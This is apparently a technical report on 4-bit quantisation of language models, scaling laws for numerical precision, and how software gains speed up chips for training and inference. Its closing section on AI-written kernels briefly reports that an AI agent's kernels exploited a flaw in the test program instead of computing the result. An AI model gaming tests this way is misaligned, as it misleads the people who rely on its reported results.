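Suppose the activations reach 32 in one channel and 2 in its neighbour, and the weights in both reach 0.5. The factors are then 8 and 2, and dividing by them reduces the largest activations to 4 and 1. Without this step, the FP4 scale would be 32/6 = 5.33, and an activation of 1.2 in the second channel would round to zero. With it, the scale is 4/6 = 0.667, and the same activation rounds to the equivalent of 1.33. The drawback is that the largest weights in the two channels, which were equal, now differ fourfold.

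Two other common methods mainly quantize the weights. GPTQ rounds them in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. AWQ uses the activations that the weights multiply to identify the most important weights, then rescales channels to protect them.

Khaki, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the cloud company Nebius and MIT, tested such methods in *VR-SparseQuant*. They used Rubin's 4-bit format, which combines FP4 values with 8-bit block scales that have five exponent bits. Their wider range removes the need for NVFP4's FP32 scale. Perplexity, where lower is better, was almost the same in both formats on one model (8.67 and 8.66). The table compares BF16 with 4-bit weights alone and with 4-bit weights and activations. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

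| Model and method | Perplexity | AIME 2026 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, BF16 | 8.05 | 87.8 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Nearest rounding, weights only | 8.43 | 71.1 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Nearest rounding, weights and activations | 8.67 | 58.9 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| AWQ, weights and activations | 8.57 | 80.0 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, BF16 | 5.33 | 87.8 | 59.9 | 72.6 |
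| Nearest rounding, weights only | 6.05 | 86.7 | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| Nearest rounding, weights and activations | 6.85 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 61.6 |
| AWQ, weights and activations | 5.62 | 81.1 | 61.3 | 71.3 |

The loss in accuracy depends on the task. With plain rounding, Qwen3.5-4B lost 29 points on AIME and only 3 on MMLU-Pro. AIME problems need long chains of reasoning, and each step builds on text the model has already generated, so small errors have more chances to grow. The AIME scores are also noisy. The test has 30 questions and each score averages three runs, so one answer in one run is worth 1.1 points. Perplexity gives a steadier ranking, and 4-bit activations made it worse in every pair of tests.

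NVIDIA's own conversions of larger models lose less accuracy. NVIDIA tested its NVFP4 version of MiniMax-M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, against the 8-bit original and lists both sets of scores for five benchmarks on the model's page. The largest drop was 1.0 point, on a test of reasoning over long documents, and the GPQA Diamond score fell from 92.5% to 91.9%. The comparison doesn't include any accuracy lost in the earlier conversion to 8 bits.

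### A new use for sparsity

Khaki and colleagues also found a way to use Rubin's sparse matrix instructions without pruning the model. A sparse FP4 operand stores two of every four values, along with their positions. Their method writes the activations as the sum of two such operands, one with a coarse scale and one with a fine scale. Together the operands store four values for every four activations, the same as ordinary FP4, but a value in the second operand can be used to correct the first.

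For example, with a scale of 1, ordinary FP4 rounds the activations 6, 5, 0.3 and 0.05 to 6, 4, 0.5 and 0. In the new method, the coarse operand stores 6 and 4 for the first two activations. The fine operand, with a scale of 0.25, stores a correction of 1 for the second activation and 0.25 for the third. The operands add up to 6, 5, 0.25 and 0, so the largest error falls from 1 to 0.05.

With nearest rounding, this raised the AIME score from 58.9% to 67.8% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 78.9% to 86.7% on Nemotron 3 Nano. After AWQ the gains were smaller, and Qwen's AIME score fell slightly. Choosing and storing the positions also takes time. For inputs of 16 rows or more, the matrix kernels ran 7–27% slower than ordinary FP4 kernels. They were 1.7–3.1 times as fast as BF16 kernels, although Rubin's FP4 peak is 8.75 times its BF16 peak.

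### Training with simulated quantisation

Developers who can still train the model can also use quantisation-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while it learns, so it can adapt to the rounding error. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024), developers usually quantise the finished model first and turn to quantisation-aware training if the result is too poor.

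DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company did this for the expert weights:

1. The optimiser keeps master weights in FP32.
2. At each step, the program rounds them to MXFP4.
3. It converts the result to FP8 without further loss, and the forward and backward passes use these FP8 weights.
4. It applies the resulting gradients to the FP32 master weights as if no rounding had happened.

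The last step is necessary because rounding hides small changes. With a scale of 0.1, a master weight of 0.14 rounds to 0.15, and the rounded value jumps to 0.2 only when updates push the master weight above 0.175. The true gradient of this step function is zero almost everywhere, so the optimiser could not use it to improve the weights. Researchers call the workaround the straight-through estimator.

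The conversion to FP8 is exact because E4M3 has two more exponent bits than FP4, enough to cover the different power-of-two scales of the small blocks. For example, an FP4 value of 1.5 in a block with a scale of 0.25 becomes 0.375, which FP8 can store. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its FP8 training software unchanged.

This procedure doesn't speed up training, but it helps afterwards and during reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek generates answers with real FP4 weights. The answers used for training then come from the same model that users will get.

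### Models released in 4 bits

Since 2025, several developers have published models whose original files are in 4 bits. All those in the table are mixtures of experts.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Expert weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | MXFP4 | 16 bits |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | INT4 | 16 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | MXFP4 | FP8 |
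| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | MXFP4 | MXFP8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | MXFP4 | MXFP8 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniMax | 2026 | NVFP4 | NVFP4 |

OpenAI used MXFP4 to reduce the memory its gpt-oss models need. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and a 60.8-gibibyte file, so it fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one runs on systems with 16 gigabytes.

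Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reports that INT4 roughly doubled the generation speed of its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. The file takes up 594 gigabytes, compared with about a terabyte for an earlier version, Kimi K2 Instruct, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. Moonshot explains in its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, that reasoning models often lose a lot of quality when quantised because they write such long answers, so it used quantisation-aware training in the last stage. Moonshot calls the speedup lossless, but every score on the card comes from the INT4 model, with no 16-bit scores for comparison. The scores therefore show that a 4-bit model can be very good, but not how much quality, if any, it lost through quantisation.

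Moonshot also chose INT4 to suit older chips. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* points out that export restrictions keep Blackwell out of China, so Moonshot designed for Hopper, which has no FP4 mode. Baseten, which serves models, had to convert the INT4 weights to NVFP4 to run them on eight B200s.

According to its model page, DeepSeek keeps its base models in FP8 and trains only the final versions in mixed FP4 and FP8. It uses FP4 for the expert weights and for the index that selects relevant earlier tokens, which speeds up attention over long texts. Reducing the index's scores from FP32 to BF16 made the selection step twice as fast, and it still picked 99.7% of the same entries.

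Moonshot has since moved to the industry-standard formats. The Kimi K3 technical report, as quoted in the forum thread *BF16 when?*, describes quantisation-aware training from the start of fine-tuning, with MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations. The thread began with a request for a BF16 version, but a model trained this way doesn't necessarily have one.

Most of these models therefore get the memory savings of 4 bits but not the full speed of FP4 arithmetic. Khaki and colleagues measured how quality changes when the expert activations also move to 4 bits. On gpt-oss-20b, moving them to MXFP4 lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 71.7% to 69.4%, and the team's two-operand method raised it to 70.9%. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, moving the expert activations from MXFP8 to MXFP4 changed scores on four benchmarks by between +0.6 and −1.6 points.

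### How many bits are best?

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer asked which number format gives the best accuracy for a fixed number of stored bits. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes up the same space as a 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models of 19 million to 176 billion parameters from families such as OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-2, with weights of 3 to 16 bits and activations of 16 bits. Accuracy on four tests of language understanding and common sense rose steadily as they cut the weights from 16 bits to 4 and used the saved space for a larger model. At 3 bits the trend reversed, and the largest OPT and Pythia models gave nearly random answers.

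They could not fit a simple formula, so their law is a set of almost parallel curves, one for each number of bits. Small blocks helped most. Reducing the block size from 1,024 weights to 64 added only 0.24 bits per weight but improved accuracy almost as much as going from 4 bits to 5. The only exception to the 4-bit rule was the largest BLOOM model, where 3 bits did slightly but not significantly better.

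Those models had seen little data by current standards. OPT and BLOOM, at their largest, had trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B trained on about 2,000. Kumar and colleagues tested whether that matters. They trained 465 small language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and quantised each to several lengths afterwards. For models trained in BF16, the increase in loss followed this formula:

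added loss = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/γ)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after quantisation. The other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b are about equal, the added loss depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. It also grows by a constant factor for each bit removed. If that factor were 3, for illustration, going from 8 bits to 4 would multiply the added loss by 3⁴, or 81.

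The formula implies that beyond some point, training on more data makes the quantised model worse, because the penalty for rounding keeps growing while the original model's loss falls by less and less. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their most heavily trained small models. They attribute it to a model packing more information into each weight as it trains, which makes every rounding error more harmful.

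They fitted a second law for training in short formats, which treats a model as if it had fewer parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The cube appears because the weights, activations and KV cache each contribute a factor. If training compute is proportional to N × D × P, training at 7–8 bits gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget, and going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. The 4-bit result of 2022 is compatible with this because it counted only stored weights and kept activations in 16 bits.

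Later researchers have accepted the trend more readily than Kumar's formula. According to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), Ouyang and colleagues also found that fully trained models lose more from quantisation than undertrained or larger ones. But *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) reports that Sun and colleagues found Kumar's law fits floating-point formats poorly, and it proposes a simpler law that fits quantisation better. Kumar and colleagues had fitted their law to integer formats, using models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion.

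Under the law, models trained in fewer bits also degrade less when quantised, which favours the method OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek chose. NVIDIA's result on MiniMax-M3 suggests that the predicted harm from overtraining remains small at 4 bits for at least one large modern model, given small blocks and carefully chosen scales.

### Fewer than 4 bits

The large releases in the table all stop at about 4 bits, partly because of hardware. Neither Blackwell nor Rubin has a matrix instruction for formats shorter than 4 bits, so 3-bit or 2-bit weights save memory but have to be expanded before the chip can multiply them.

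Using fewer than 4 bits can still be worthwhile for very large models. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts of Kimi K3 in 2.5 bits per weight, using values that adapt to each group of weights. At 2.5 bits, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take about 875 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight H200s (roughly 1,130 gigabytes) and leaves room for a long text. In MXFP4 they would take nearly 1,500 gigabytes, too much for that server. Other methods mix bit widths within one model, as *SignRoundV2* (2025) does with 2-bit and 4-bit weights.

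Ternary models go further, allowing each weight only the values −1, 0 and 1, or about 1.58 bits. Researchers train them that way from the start, because rounding a finished model so coarsely would ruin it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such models often use a different architecture as well, which can close much of the gap their law predicts. Ternary weights have not replaced 4-bit weights in the largest open models, so the 2022 recommendation still stands for general use.

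### What a serving engine has to change

A new number format needs new kernels, often one set for training and another for inference. For 4-bit attention, *Attn-QAT* (2026) describes a training kernel that simulates NVFP4. It uses Blackwell's conversion instructions where they exist and emulates them with bit operations on older GPUs. The fast inference kernel is separate CUDA code. Developers sometimes supply kernels with the model, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3's attention, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

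Without such kernels, an engine has to use a longer format. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, AMD's MI355X could not run the original FP4 and FP8 files. Shan, Quilici and Chen (*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026) therefore had to test a version entirely in FP8, which produced one or two tokens per second for each user. Working FP4 kernels for the experts followed within days.

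The engine also has to read the model's files. *QUASAR* (2026) lists released versions of Qwen3.5-4B in INT4 with one scale per 128 weights, INT4 with one scale per 32 weights, and NVFP4, each of which needs its own layout. When NVIDIA converted DeepSeek-V4-Pro to NVFP4, SGLang needed a patch to run the result. The patched engine detects the format from a configuration file.

Training software has to match these layouts too. An engine may merge the query, key and value weights into a single multiplication with one shared scale, so *QATFactory* (2026), a framework for quantisation-aware training, computes that scale during training and then packs the weights into the engine's layout without rounding them again. Converting between formats later isn't always exact. Khaki and colleagues could recode gpt-oss's MXFP4 weights into Rubin's format exactly because every scale in the file had an exact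 equivalent, but MiniMax's weights had blocks of 16, and rounding them again in blocks of 32 added error.

The KV cache's format is chosen separately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a main cache stored in FP4 with the same block scales as NVFP4, which nearly halves the storage of DeepSeek's earlier FP8 cache. The cache omits NVFP4's FP32 scale because its numbers are too small to need one. Each entry has 512 numbers, and normalisation limits their combined length to about √512, so none can exceed about 22.6, while the format reaches 2,688. The engine converts the cache back to a longer format before attention, so the chip doesn't need an instruction for the cache's format. The cache for attention to nearby tokens stayed in FP8 because it was more sensitive to rounding.

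Finally, someone has to check the output, because a faulty kernel may not crash. Shan and colleagues found that a kernel in TensorRT-LLM was written for 4,096 numbers per token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers had removed the check that rejected other sizes. For more than a week, the engine produced invalid text with its default settings.

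## Repeated measurements on the same chip: what later software adds

A new chip or model usually runs slowly at first because programmers have not yet written all the kernels it needs. Repeating the same task on the same hardware later shows how much speed software has added, since the chip's peak rate has not changed. Published gains range from none in seven months to more than a hundredfold in one month, and much of the difference comes from how slow the first result was.

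### MLPerf inference

MLPerf is a family of speed tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, with separate rounds for training and inference about every six months. Chip makers and cloud companies submit the results. In the closed division, everyone runs the same model to the same accuracy target but may choose the number format and write new kernels. Inference tests have an offline version, where all requests are available at the start, and a server version, where requests arrive at random times and the system has to answer within a time limit.

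The largest recent gain is on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA reports that a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs delivered up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second in the April 2026 server test as in the round six months earlier. The cloud company Nebius made the faster submission. If the rack costs the same to run, a 2.7-fold gain cuts the cost of each token by 63%.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* attributes the gain to kernels and scheduling and does not list a change of number format. TensorRT-LLM got faster kernels and fused several small operations into one, which saves the time the chip spends starting each of them. It also spread attention work more evenly over the GPUs. NVIDIA's Dynamo software let engineers run prompt reading and answer generation on separate GPUs and tune each for its own bottleneck.

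Because of the time limit, such improvements can raise throughput by a larger factor than they speed up any single kernel. When each step takes less time, the engine can serve more users at once within the limit, and the larger batch makes better use of the tensor cores.

Throughput rose much less over the same six months on a smaller model and an older chip. Lambda ran Llama 3.1 8B on a server with eight B200s and got up to 9% more throughput than the previous round's best results on identical hardware, after moving from TensorRT-LLM 1.0 to 1.2 and to a newer release of CUDA. Llama 3.1 8B is an ordinary transformer that fits on one GPU, so it needs none of the communication between experts that DeepSeek-R1 does. Engineers had also had years to tune that kind of model, whereas the rack had only just gone on sale when it produced its first DeepSeek-R1 results.

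Replacing the chip improved performance less than rewriting its software did. In CoreWeave's MLPerf results, racks of Blackwell Ultra GPUs were 14% faster than racks of ordinary Blackwell GPUs in server mode and 34% faster offline. AMD advertised a 3.1-fold gain from the April 2026 round, but it was comparing two generations of chips, as The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out. That figure is therefore not comparable with NVIDIA's 2.7-fold gain from software.

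### MLPerf training

Training rounds measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. They are harder to use for this purpose because companies submit their fastest time on whatever number of GPUs they have available. The table compares the record times NVIDIA lists for version 5.1 (November 2025) and version 6.0 (June 2026).

| Model | Version 5.1 | Version 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 minutes, 5,120 Blackwell | 7.07 minutes, 8,192 Blackwell |
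| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 minutes, 512 Blackwell Ultra | 4.46 minutes, 1,024 Blackwell |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 12.5 minutes, 1,152 Blackwell | 17.1 minutes, 512 Blackwell Ultra |
| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendations) | 0.71 minutes, 64 Blackwell | 0.67 minutes, 64 Blackwell Ultra |
| Llama 2 70B, LoRA | 0.40 minutes, 512 Blackwell Ultra | 0.40 minutes, 512 Blackwell Ultra |

Only the last row has the same chip and the same number of GPUs in both rounds, and its time did not change. This run uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small extra matrices instead of the full weights, and it lasts only 24 seconds. Start-up and communication take up much of such a short run, so it is a poor test of kernels.

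The record training time for Llama 3.1 405B fell by 29%, but the run used 1.6 times as many GPUs, so total GPU time rose by 13%, from 51,200 to about 57,900 GPU-minutes. Larger clusters lose more time to communication, so the software may have improved even though total GPU time rose. NVIDIA credits the new records partly to better coordination of the cluster and its network.

*MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that training Llama 3.1 8B took 11.59 minutes on Lambda's Blackwell Ultra system, 18.7% faster than in the previous round.

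### A year of software on the H100

Since MLPerf training entries change so much between rounds, a series of controlled runs on the H100 is better evidence. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 128 H100s using successive versions of NVIDIA's training software. They kept the batch size, the text length and the way the model was split across GPUs the same. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second per GPU, calculated from the H100's peak rates of 990 in BF16 and 1,980 in FP8.

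| | January 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, utilisation | 34% | 54% |
| BF16, speed | 337 | 535 |
| FP8, utilisation | 29.5% | 39.5% |
| FP8, speed | 584 | 782 |

Training sped up by 57% in BF16 and 34% in FP8 on hardware that had been in wide use since 2023. Patel and Nishball attribute this to NVIDIA's faster fused matrix kernels in cuDNN and cuBLAS, and to communication routines that use fewer SMs, leaving more for the model.

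The table also shows that a shorter format can bring a smaller gain than expected. FP8 training was 1.73 times as fast as BF16 training in January, but only 1.46 times as fast by December. FP8 does not speed up work outside the tensor cores, such as communication, and the faster 16-bit kernels helped the BF16 run more. The energy ratio in December was similar, at 1.48, with 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8.

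At $1.42 per GPU-hour, the cost of training on a million tokens in FP8 fell from 72 cents to 54.2 cents in a year, with no new hardware. For the 300 billion tokens of the original GPT-3 run, that cuts the bill by about a quarter, from $218,000 to $162,000.

The gains then shrank. Llama 3 8B training got only slightly faster between November 2024 and April 2025, nearly two years after H100s began to arrive in volume. BF16 utilisation for Llama 3 405B was about 54% on 576 to 2,304 GPUs, the same as for GPT-3. Tuned matrix multiplication kernels reach 80–85% on the H100, and most of the gap between the two figures comes from work outside those kernels.

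These conditions are favourable because the runs used NVIDIA's own cluster and training software, which gets new features before PyTorch does. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, it reached 41% in BF16, and 38% in a later phase with long texts, which needed more communication.

As of August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no large training run completed on Blackwell's 72-GPU GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the copper connections inside the racks kept failing. They put the cost of owning and running a GB200 at 1.6 times that of an H100, so the H100 was the better buy until programmers could make the GB200 at least 1.6 times as fast.

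In more recent NVIDIA tests of DeepSeek-V3 training on 256 GPUs, each GB300 ran at 1,648 trillion operations per second, compared with 606 trillion in earlier results on the GB200. NVIDIA presents this as a gain of about three times from one generation to the next, but the two chips have the same peak rates in BF16 and FP8, and the GB300 is faster only in FP4. If the newer run also switched from FP8 to NVFP4, and gained the same 1.73 times speedup that the switch gave Llama 3.1 405B training on the GB300, a factor of about 1.6 would remain for kernels, scheduling and the GB300's other improvements. Rerunning the GB200 test with current software would probably give well over 606 trillion.

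### How much of the peak whole runs reach

The utilisation of complete runs indicates how much speed is left to recover. Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at Together AI, estimates utilisation at about 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his argument about whether AI hardware is reaching its limits, adds that utilisation during inference is often below 10%. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, estimates about 37% for DeepSeek-V3.

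The two figures for DeepSeek-V3 are compatible. Each token passes through 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and training takes about six operations for each of them, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining:

operations = 14.8 trillion × 6 × 37 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

speed = 3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.66 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion per second for each GPU

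This leaves out the attention scores, so the true speed was slightly higher. The calculated speed is 35% of the H800's BF16 peak of 990 trillion operations per second and 17% of its FP8 peak. The higher published estimate is close to the BF16 result, and Fu's is close to the FP8 result.

The same calculation applies to Llama 4. Meta said that it trained the largest version, Behemoth, in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion operations per second each, which is 20% of an H100's FP8 peak and 39% of its BF16 peak. The table applies the same division to newer results, with speeds in trillions of operations per second per GPU.

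| Training run or test | Speed | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak | Share of FP4 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 343 | 35% | 17% | – |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, H100 | 390 | 39% | 20% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 test, GB200 | 606 | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 test, GB300 | 1,648 | 66% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B test in NVFP4, GB300 | 3,633 | 145% | 73% | 24% |

The last row uses one of NVIDIA's NVFP4 training tests. The same run reaches 145% or 24% of the chip's peak, depending on which format's peak is the denominator. Dividing by the peak of the format that the run mostly used shows how much of the chip's capacity the software uses. Dividing by the peak of the shortest format shows how much speed would be available if the model still trained well with every step in that format, which no recipe has achieved.

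The best FP8 results for whole training steps are about 43% of the peak, so a run at 20% cannot be expected to become five times as fast. Those results come from Patel and Nishball's H100 tests of Llama 3 405B and NVIDIA's GB300 test of Llama 3.1 405B. Both models are dense (every token uses every weight). The DeepSeek-V3 test, on a mixture of experts, reached at most a third of the FP8 peak. On this evidence, better software could make a run like DeepSeek's about twice as fast in the same format. A larger speedup would require shorter formats or a model designed to suit the chip better.

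### InferenceX and DeepSeek-V4

MLPerf rounds are too far apart to show what happens in the first weeks after a model comes out. To show this, SemiAnalysis built InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), an open benchmark that reruns its tests nightly. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that the benchmark reports both the tokens per second a GPU produces and the tokens per second each user receives. Serving more users at once raises the first and lowers the second, so the result for each chip is a curve. SemiAnalysis also converts the results into dollars per million tokens.

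The benchmark uses publicly available software and settings, and SemiAnalysis publishes even bad results so that later runs have a baseline. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, in late April 2026, and Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tracked it for the next 43 days.

| Chip | Gain | Time taken | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | more than 100× | about a month | dedicated kernels in place of PyTorch's general ones, FP4 for the experts |
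| B300 | 3× | under a week | a single large FP4 kernel for all the experts, experts spread over four GPUs instead of eight |
| B200 | 1.7× | six weeks | FP4 kernels for the experts, more GPUs sharing the experts, better scheduling |

AMD's huge gain reflects the unoptimized software of the first day more than the chip. The engine began with general-purpose PyTorch code for many steps, and the first round of fixes brought the largest relative improvement. After the FP4 expert kernels, AMD wrote a kernel for the model's new connections between layers, which run at every layer, and the MI355X overtook NVIDIA's older H200 for the first time when serving many users at modest speeds. By 19 May, AMD had replaced the last of the general-purpose code.

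The B200 is a better guide to what software adds to a chip that already works, because NVIDIA's chips ran the model in vLLM and SGLang as soon as it was public. At 50 tokens per second per user, the B200 produced about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt of data-centre power on the first day, and nearly 500,000 by 5 June. A B200 needs about 2.17 kilowatts with its share of cooling and other equipment, so throughput per GPU rose from roughly 650 tokens per second to 1,085.

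DeepSeek contributed one of the main kernels. In a mixture of experts spread over several GPUs, the GPUs send each token to those that hold its experts, run two matrix multiplications there and send the results back. Older kernels finish each stage for all the experts before starting the next. DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel divides the experts into groups and starts each group as soon as its tokens arrive, so the GPUs multiply matrices for some experts while they exchange data for others. For the smaller V4-Flash model, DeepSeek calculated a maximum speedup of 1.92 times over a kernel without overlap. Shan and colleagues infer that the kernel without overlap must spend nearly half its time on communication.

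SGLang added multi-token prediction three days after the release. The model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks the predictions together, using arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while the chip reads weights from memory. This sped up answers for small groups of users. With large batches, the tensor cores are already busy, and the extra work on wrong predictions outweighs the savings from correct ones.

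Some of the gain on the GB300 racks came from dividing work differently among GPUs rather than from new kernels. Engineers spread the experts over 16 GPUs instead of 8. For each group of GPUs generating answers, they also raised the number of groups reading prompts from one or two to between four and twelve. Shan and colleagues credit both this change and a 4-bit expert kernel, so the share of each is unclear. The racks also had a large advantage from the outset. With separate GPUs for prompts and answers, the GB200 racks produced up to five times as much per GPU as B200 servers in some settings, although the two chips differ in peak speed by only about a tenth.

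When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, only NVIDIA's software worked well on the first day. For DeepSeek-V4, Huawei's software also worked well on the first day, because Huawei prepared kernels for its Ascend chips before the release and DeepSeek designed the model partly with those chips in mind. AMD's software was delayed by about a month. Kernel writers and model designers can remove much of the delay by working together before a release.

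### Who runs the benchmark

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these results. It sells subscriptions, cost models for AI hardware and estimates of chip shipments, and the DeepSeek-V4 article promotes several of them. Only paying readers can see the article's detailed cost comparison. The benchmark's supporters include OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave rents out NVIDIA GPUs and supplied the GB300 racks for the tests, in which the GB300 came first. NVIDIA and AMD engineers also help with the software for their companies' chips. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and outsiders can inspect and rerun the code.

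The workload matters as much as the publisher. The early tests sent single requests, typically with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, from August 2026, added traffic from coding agents, which the company considers more realistic. It says it spent more than $3 million on the data. The tests run on more than 1,000 chips. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes long sessions in which an agent pauses, starts several helpers in parallel and keeps reusing the same text, so the engine has to store and find its KV cache efficiently. The session lengths and timings come from programmers who agreed to share their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

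Companies also tune their software to the benchmark. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, partners submitted more than 50 code changes to the main serving engines, guided by the new test. Other users of those engines get the changes too, so the benchmark speeds up the software improvements it measures. The gains may be smaller for people whose traffic differs from the benchmark's.

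Software can still make older chips faster in some conditions. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report on TileRT, an engine that compiles all the steps of generating a token into one kernel that runs continuously. Other engines start many kernels per token, and the time spent starting them adds up when each token takes only a few milliseconds. On one B200 server, TileRT generated up to 500 tokens per second for a user of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model in FP8, roughly a threefold gain. NVIDIA had announced the B200 two years earlier. The gain applies to fast answers for few users, where tensor core speed hardly matters.

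### Epoch AI's inference index

Measurements like these led Epoch AI to stop using arithmetic speed alone to compare chips for inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that a chip's inference performance can improve much more than you would expect from its operations per second. The new *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

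Li then combined the index with estimates of chip sales. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Most of the growth in either measure comes from companies buying more and newer chips. The ratio between the two is 1.8, so the average unit of 8-bit arithmetic capacity could run 1.8 times as much inference at the end of the year as at the start.

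Memory speed probably explains little of that. For every 1,000 FP8 operations at its peak rate, an H100 can read 1.7 bytes from memory, a GB200 1.6 and Rubin only 1.1. Links between chips are a likelier cause, because NVLink connects 72 GPUs in a GB200 or GB300 rack but only eight in a B200 server. In a rack, DeepSeek-V4's experts fit on one fast network, and more GPUs share the work of reading their weights. The fivefold advantage of racks over servers in Shan and colleagues' tests also supports this explanation. Larger memories may also help, since agents reuse long texts and the engine has to store their KV caches.

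Software may also account for part of the 1.8 if the scores reflect measured serving speeds, because engineers were learning to use the racks during the same year. But Li's index compares hardware, so it doesn't estimate software progress. The effect of the larger racks may not repeat, because Rubin's racks also have 72 GPUs. Further gains from communication will have to come from faster links and better scheduling.

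### Kernels written by AI

AI can already shorten tuning time for a single kernel. Nobody has yet shown that it shortens the wait between a chip's release and software that uses it well. That wait also depends on serving engines, number formats and tests.

*KernelBench* (2025), from researchers at Stanford, tests whether a model can turn PyTorch code into a faster CUDA kernel, using 250 tasks that range from single operations to whole networks. A kernel counts only if its output is correct and it beats the reference by a chosen factor. When the benchmark came out, the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of tasks. By early 2026, *CUDA Agent*, a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels, beat PyTorch's compiler on all of the easier tasks and about 90% of the hardest.

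That progress is rapid, but the target is easy. PyTorch's compiler falls well short of the best hand-written kernels, so beating it does not mean matching a kernel like FlashAttention-4.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, started from code that experts had already tuned. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication kernel for Google's own chips, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup saves 19% of the kernel's running time, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training run. AlphaEvolve also edited the compiler's output for a FlashAttention kernel on GPUs, which made that kernel 32% faster. Google said the system reduced this kind of tuning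 from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

Automatic tests have to be hard to exploit. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that it said wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Other programmers found that some of the kernels exploited a flaw in the test program instead of doing the calculation, and the company acknowledged the mistake. Human engineers can also miss invalid results, as with the TensorRT-LLM kernel that returned invalid text for over a week.

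Humans still direct most of the published work on the largest kernels. Together AI describes models that write fast GPU kernels with human guidance. Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning DeepSeek-V4 in its first weeks took thousands of engineering hours, and they name the engineers behind the main gains.

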